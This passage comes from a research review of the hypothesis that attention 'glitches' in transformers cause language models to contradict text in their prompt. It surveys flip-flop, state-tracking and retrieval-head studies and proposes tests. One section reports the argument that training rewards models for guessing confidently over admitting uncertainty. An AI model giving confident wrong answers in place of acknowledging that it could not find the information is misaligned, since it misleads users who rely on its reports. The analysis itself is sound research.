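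The abstract's claim is also weaker than the conclusion's. The abstract attributes "some of" the closed-domain hallucinations to glitches, while the conclusion attributes to them a "non-negligible portion" of the reasoning errors that occur in practice. Neither gives a number, so a handful of confirmed cases would support the abstract's claim, and hardly any result could refute it.

### What the hypothesis leaves open

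The general definition of a glitch as a failed hard retrieval doesn't specify, for ordinary text, what counts as a retrieval, what the correct result is, or which component has to produce it.

In a document, the item to recall may be a name, a number or a whole argument instead of a bit, and the rule may be "first mentioned" instead of "most recent". The correct result can also be a matter of judgment. If a news report gives a death toll of 12 and later corrects it to 15, a summary that gives the toll as 12 is wrong, but one that gives it as "at least 12" arguably isn't.

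Choosing the component is even harder. If the component is the whole network, every wrong answer about the prompt is a glitch, and the hypothesis is true by definition. If it is a single head, most heads in the small flip-flop networks would be failing even when the network answers correctly, because they spread their attention and share the work. A useful definition has to fall between the two, perhaps a group of heads or layers, but Liu and colleagues don't choose one.

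### Sums and light switches

The first evidence from real language models came from addition problems, in which the carry acts as a flip-flop. Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 six sums with 4, 8 or 16 digits per number. Both models solved the 4-digit sums and failed on the 16-digit ones, and only GPT-4 solved the 8-digit ones. They picked the sums by hand to show errors and acknowledged that a different prompt might have produced reliable answers.

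The wrong answers allow a rough check of the explanation. A lost carry makes the next digit one too low, or turns a 0 into a 9. For 9,991,999,919,909,993 + 6,109,199,190,990,097, GPT-4 answered 16,101,199,100,890,090 instead of 16,101,199,110,900,090. The three wrong digits are what the sum gives if the carry is lost at two points. Both points come just after a column whose digits add up to 9, which should have passed the carry on unchanged.

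A faulty flip-flop would make this kind of error, but the other five wrong answers don't fit. GPT-4's second wrong answer ends in 196 instead of 200, although the last digit of a sum doesn't depend on any carry. On both 8-digit sums, GPT-3.5 wrote a 0 where the answer has a 5, but a lost carry would have given a 4.

Liu and colleagues also translated flip-flop strings into stories. "Alice turns the light on" and "Alice turns the light off" are the write instructions, and Bob eating a banana or an apple stands for the ignore instructions. After one worked example, the model had to complete "The light is turned". The team tested three sizes of GPT-2, a Pythia model and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX on 500 stories of each length. The larger models did best, but all the models became less accurate as the stories grew longer.

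A decline with length shows that these models had no dependable procedure, but not what went wrong. They had to infer the task from a single example, which the team acknowledged can cause failures unrelated to glitches. Nobody knows how much the stories resemble the models' training text, so the test is not evidence for or against the claim about training coverage.

GPT-4 did better when the team explained the rules of the flip-flop language to it in ChatGPT. It answered correctly on sequences up to length 400 but wrongly at length 1,000. In the published error, it took `w`, `i` and `r` to stand for "white", "ink" and "read" and described switching ink on and off on a sheet of paper. It had lost track of the rules, so the error doesn't show whether it could have found the last write.

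Newer models handle such stories much better. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, described three rooms and five switches. Pressing a switch turns a given room's light on, turns it off or leaves it alone, so each room is a flip-flop. In another of their tasks, three people keep swapping the objects in their hands. A swap is reversible, and its effect depends on who held what before, so no single earlier event settles the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after ten updates, over 50 stories per task, with and without an instruction to write out the reasoning:

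| Model | Lights | Lights, with reasoning | Swaps | Swaps, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45 | 53 | 38 | 36 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 41 | 78 | 42 | 38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66 | 52 | 36 | 34 |
| Llama 3 70B | 68 | 98 | 24 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

Always choosing the most common answer would score 54% on lights and 43% on swaps. Several models do no better, so their errors reflect a lack of skill rather than occasional glitches. GPT-4o is nearly perfect, but 50 stories without an error only show that its error rate is probably below 6%. It also wrote longer answers to longer stories whether or not the prompt asked for reasoning, so its scores don't measure what it can do in a single step.

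### Old values in place of the latest one

Tests with many updates are closer to the flip-flop language and much harder. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates to 46 items, such as "visual art" or "tools". Each item received between 3 and 400 values, interleaved with updates to the others, and the model then had to report the latest value of every item. In effect, the task is 46 flip-flops, each with hundreds of possible values instead of two.

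Every model's accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. Accuracy fell more slowly in larger models, but the size of the context window, the most text a model can process at once, made no significant difference. Telling the models to forget or ignore the earlier updates helped very little.

Wang and Sun also kept the stream the same and changed only how many items the model had to report. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was nearly 100% accurate with two items and below 5% with all 46. This doesn't fit a simple glitch account well. If each lookup failed independently at a fixed rate, accuracy per item wouldn't depend on how many other items the model looked up. The drop suggests that the failures have a shared cause, which Wang and Sun compare to limited working memory in humans.

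Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test on 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, with up to 300 updates per item. They asked for the first value of each item as well as the latest. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with 3 updates to 3% with 300. Accuracy on the first value also started at about 94%, stayed near that level up to 50 updates, and fell to 25% at 300.

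They then sorted 9,753 wrong answers to questions about the latest value:

| What the model gave | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| An earlier value of the same item | 56.1% |
| No value | 42.5% |
| A value of a different item | 0.7% |
| A nearly correct value | 0.7% |
| A value that never appeared in the stream | 0.2% |

These figures give some support to the claim that retrieval failures appear as contradictions of the text. The typical wrong answer is an out-of-date value, much as a flip-flop network can wrongly return an overwritten bit. But the figures also suggest that such failures rarely cause a model to invent something, the kind of hallucination described in the GPT-4 report. Wang and Sun found a growing number of invented values at the highest loads, so how often this happens is unsettled.

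Unlike attention glitches, the errors are not sporadic, since the error rate is 97%. They also differ from glitches in how they cluster. With 200 or more updates, session accuracy alternated between above 85% and below 5%, so the 46 lookups in a session tended to succeed or fail together. Chattaraj and Raj interpret this as attention giving all the weight to one candidate. A model that settles on the wrong rule for the whole answer, such as "give an early value", would produce the same pattern.

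The severity of this weakness varies by model. Chattaraj and Raj combine the accuracy at all update counts into a score with a maximum of about 188. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178.4 on first values and 170.3 on latest values, while OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 and 22.0. Chattaraj and Raj don't explain why Claude does so much better on latest values, but its score shows that a current language model can track them fairly well even under heavy load.

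### Retrieval heads

Behavioural tests can't show that a language model contains flip-flop-like parts. The best evidence for such parts comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle could answer. A head counts as copying a token if it puts its largest weight on that token in the needle while the model outputs the same token. Its retrieval score is

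$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where k is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head h copied.

Wu and colleagues examined models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen 1.5 families. They used the term "retrieval heads" for heads with an average score above 0.1, which made up only about 3% to 6% of the heads in every model. Models trained further for longer texts or for chat kept largely the same retrieval heads as their base models.

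When the team switched off the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, every model scored below 50 on the needle test. Switching off random other heads had a much smaller effect. One needle described eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. With the retrieval heads off, the model recommended going to the beach, a fluent and plausible answer unrelated to the text.

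This shows that disabling retrieval can cause closed-domain hallucinations, but it isn't enough to support the hypothesis, which concerns intact heads that occasionally fail. Wu and colleagues also looked at errors in unmodified models. When a model copied from the wrong place, its retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong passage. When it made something up, they attended mostly to the first token of the input, a typical attention sink. These are the closest observations so far to an attention glitch in a real language model.

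The retrieval head results don't establish the direction of cause. A head may attend to the first token because an earlier part of the network failed to supply the information it needs to find the right one. The needle test also differs from a flip-flop task. The needle occurs once and is deliberately unrelated to the surrounding text, so the head can find it by content alone. In a flip-flop task, the model has to choose between several writes that differ mainly in position. Retrieval heads are therefore good evidence that models have parts that look things up, but not that they have parts that reliably choose the latest version.

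Later work confirms, with some qualifications, that these heads matter on realistic tasks. In *DeCoRe* (2024), switching off more retrieval heads in Llama 3 8B steadily lowered the factual consistency of its news summaries. The correlation between the number of heads switched off and the score was −0.93, compared with −0.94 for random heads. The random results varied more, which *DeCoRe* takes as a sign that retrieval heads are more important. But the similar correlations show only that switching off either kind of head lowers the score steadily, not which lowers it more.

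Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, generated answers from a normal model and from a copy with its retrieval heads switched off, then trained the model to prefer the normal answers. On HELMET, a set of long-context tasks, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 46.40 to 48.68 points at 128,000 tokens. Its score for writing answers with correct citations rose from 3.09 to 5.25. Switching off other heads instead raised the HELMET score only to 47.19. Qwen3 8B gained only 0.89 points, and switching off random heads worked slightly better.

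The training examples behind this improvement were short, averaging 64 tokens per prompt and 495 per answer, so the gains at 128,000 tokens can't come from practice with very long gaps. Training coverage made by far the largest difference in the small flip-flop networks, but this result suggests that real models can also get better at long retrieval in other ways.

### Stored knowledge against the text

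The most direct rival explanation is that associations learned in training override correct information in the prompt. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a competition between the answer that the prompt supports and the one that frequent associations favour. If one association is much more common than another in the training data, a shortcut through the common one can determine the answer even though the prompt rules it out. Their test, TrapQA, asks models to tell similar scientists apart and to obey everyday constraints when a familiar answer violates them.

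This account predicts that errors will tend toward the common answer, but flip-flop errors don't tend toward either bit because the written bits are random.

*FADE* (2026) traces the competition inside a model that answers questions about images. It measures how much each part of the network pushes toward the correct answer:

| Part of the network | 40 correct answers | 10 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
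| Attention | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Feed-forward layers 16 to 22 | +8.4 | −3.5 |

Attention gathered useful evidence even when the model answered wrongly, but the feed-forward layers, where models are thought to store much of their knowledge, pushed the other way. The sample included only ten wrong answers, and the evidence came from an image instead of a text. Still, attention did nearly as well when the model was wrong as when it was right, which would be unexpected if attention glitches had caused the errors.

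A larger test compares attention with a recurrent design. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, used Pythia models, which are transformers, and Mamba models of similar size that had trained on the same data. They placed a false statement, such as one naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, among unrelated true ones and asked the question. Two worked examples in the prompt asked the model to answer only from the text. The table shows how often each model repeated the planted statement, in percent:

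| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | Pythia, 9 lines | Pythia, 31 lines | Mamba, 9 lines | Mamba, 31 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 99.4 | 94.6 | 77.5 | 50.8 |
| 1B / 790M | 98.8 | 97.3 | 91.9 | 70.9 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 98.2 | 96.4 | 26.4 | 29.4 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 99.7 | 95.5 | 93.7 | 76.3 |

Sadi and colleagues count a repeated falsehood as an error and conclude that attention makes models more vulnerable to bad input. But the prompt asked for an answer from the text, so by the closed-domain standard repeating the falsehood was faithful, and the transformers were much more faithful than the Mamba models. Recurrent networks do better on the flip-flop task, probably because the two tasks require different kinds of memory. In Sadi and colleagues' test, each fact appears once and nothing overwrites it, so the test favors lookup, which attention does well.

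Even so, the transformers did not always follow the text. In the 31-line texts, the largest Pythia model failed to repeat the planted statement in about 15 of 333 cases, and in 14 of them it gave its stored answer. This looks like stored knowledge overriding the text, but a glitch could produce the same result, because a model that fails to look up the statement still has its stored answer to give.

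Testing models on facts they did not already know separates the two possibilities, because the models have no stored answer to fall back on. Sadi and colleagues included such facts as a control, with the true statement in a 31-line text. The four Pythia models from 410M upwards got 195 of 198 right, an error rate of 1.5%, compared with about 4% when a stored answer competed with the text. Stored knowledge may therefore account for more than half of the failures, but three errors are too few to be confident.

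### Guessing, distraction and compounding

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination to incentives. Pretraining produces errors wherever a model can't distinguish true statements from false ones, and most evaluations then reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. This explains confident falsehoods about the world well, but it less obviously explains errors about a text in the prompt, where the answer is available.

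The two explanations can work together, though. A failed lookup leaves a model uncertain, and training that rewards guessing then leads it to give a confident wrong answer when it might otherwise have admitted that it couldn't find the information. In the test by Chattaraj and Raj, only 8.6% of the cases in which a model gave no latest value contained an explicit refusal. Better incentives might make such errors less harmful without making the lookup more reliable.

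Researchers also attribute errors to distraction by irrelevant content. Distraction is more a description of behaviour than a rival cause, because a flip-flop network that attends to a token it should ignore is also distracted. A glitch is a fault in retrieval, but a model might also be distracted because it misjudges which passage the question is about, in which case accurate retrieval wouldn't help.

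An early error can also cause later ones, because the model has to continue from its false statement and may need more false statements to stay consistent. Sadi and colleagues tested this on 111 wrong answers from three instruction-tuned models by rewriting the first wrong fact and letting the model continue. Substituting the correct fact cut the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%, but substituting a different wrong fact cut it about as much. When asked for the fact on its own, the models got only 2 of 111 right, so their first errors came from missing knowledge. Because compounding doesn't explain the first error, a glitch could also start such a chain.

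*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) offers another architectural explanation, based on depth instead of attention. If each new state depends on the previous one, a transformer has to compute it in a later layer, so after enough updates it runs out of layers. Early layers also can't use a result computed only in a late layer. In one of the paper's examples, a model took "bank" to mean a river bank, then said in its next answer that the bank probably had a cash machine.

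A flip-flop should largely avoid this problem. The latest write alone determines the state, so one lookup can replace the whole chain of updates, and Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts exist for some updates. Swapping objects has no equally simple shortcut. Rezaee and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B, without written reasoning, was right on 86% of light stories after four updates but only 38% of swap stories. The comparison is rough because the two tasks also differ in wording and number of possible answers, but the depth account seems to explain failures that the flip-flop hypothesis doesn't cover.

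### Does written-out reasoning remove the problem?

A model can avoid long lookups by writing down intermediate results, a method called chain-of-thought. If it writes the current state after every instruction, the latest bit is always a few tokens away, and the task becomes the step-by-step update that a recurrent network performs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work has shown this to be effective on long synthetic sequences, but they did not test it themselves.

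The method replaces one difficult lookup with many easy ones. Each must be very reliable, because a wrong state persists until the next write.

The evidence from language models is mixed. Written reasoning raised Llama 3 70B from 68% to 98% on the light stories but did not help GPT-3.5 on the swaps. Chattaraj and Raj compared six reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought by default, with 33 others. The reasoning models did better on first values, averaging 178.0 against 150.3, but had no advantage on latest values, where o1 came 35th of 39. One possible reason is that a model is unlikely to write down the state after every update in a long stream, which contains 13,800 updates when each item has 300.

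Models also need retrieval to use their own written reasoning. When Wu and colleagues switched off the retrieval heads of a Mistral model, its direct answers to knowledge and mathematics questions hardly changed, but its answers with written reasoning became much worse, because it overlooked information in the question and invented something in its place. Mozer and colleagues give an example in which a user asked Google's Gemini 3 to think of a number for a guessing game. The model chose 42 in its written reasoning, but when the user guessed 42, it answered "lower", although the written reasoning was part of its input. This is a single conversation and may not be typical, but it shows that a model can fail to use a note in its context.

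Liu and colleagues' more basic reply is that a flip-flop may sit inside a single reasoning step that the model can't divide further, so a glitch can occur within that step however many steps the model writes down. Addition shows the strength and limits of this argument. A model that starts with the leading digit needs all the carries at once, but if it writes the digits from right to left and notes each carry, every step is short. Whether a step can be divided therefore depends on how the model writes out the problem.

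Sums are easy to break into finer steps, but it is much less clear how to do this for summarising a contract with several amendments. The model has to find the clause in force for each sentence it writes, and copying out the whole contract with every change would take more text than the contract itself. Mozer and colleagues also object to chain-of-thought on principle, calling it a "cop out" for inferences that people make automatically, such as settling what a word means in context.

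### Observations that would separate the accounts

Because a failed lookup and a strong stored answer can lead to the same wrong statement, counting hallucinations won't decide between the explanations. The following tests would give different results:

| Test | If glitches cause the errors | If another account is right |
|---|---|---|
| Replace names and facts with random codes | Errors remain | Errors disappear if stored knowledge caused them |
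| Delete outdated versions of a fact from the prompt | Errors about that fact become rarer | Little change if the model misunderstands the question |
| Train two models on the same text from different random starts | Errors fall on different questions | Errors fall on the same questions if the data favour a wrong answer |
| Add training text with rare patterns of overwriting but no new facts | Errors become rarer | Little change if the causes are stored knowledge or guessing |
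| Force the responsible heads to attend to the right passage when the model errs | The answer becomes correct | The answer stays wrong if later layers override the text |

Wang and Sun have in effect done part of the first test. They assigned the values at random, so the models can't have learned in training which was the latest, and the errors persisted. Stored knowledge therefore can't be the main cause of errors about overwritten values, although it may well cause many other errors.

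The comparison of random starts builds on the wide variation between runs in the flip-flop experiments. It needs questions that the models usually answer correctly. Sadi and colleagues found that the two 2.8B models both gave false answers to the same 182 of 200 factual questions. Chance alone would produce about that much overlap, because one model gave 187 false answers and the other 195.

Forcing a head to attend to the right passage when an unmodified model hallucinates would be the most direct test of whether a retrieval failure caused that error. Wu and colleagues instead disabled heads that normally work, which shows that retrieval is necessary. To run the more direct test, researchers would have to find suitable errors and identify the heads in advance, since steering enough heads could probably produce almost any answer.

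Another option is to train two language models on the same text, one with standard attention and one with a design that passes the flip-flop tests, and compare how faithfully they summarise documents in which later statements correct earlier ones. Comparing perplexity would not be enough, because it averages over all tokens and very few of them depend on an overwritten fact.

All of these tests need to be large. If a model made one glitch in 10,000 retrievals, a test would need about 30,000 retrievals to have a 95% chance of including one. The study of planted statements used 999 prompts per model, and the light stories covered 50 per setting. Tests of that size can find weaknesses that affect a few percent of answers, but would almost certainly miss errors as rare as those the flip-flop experiments were built to detect.
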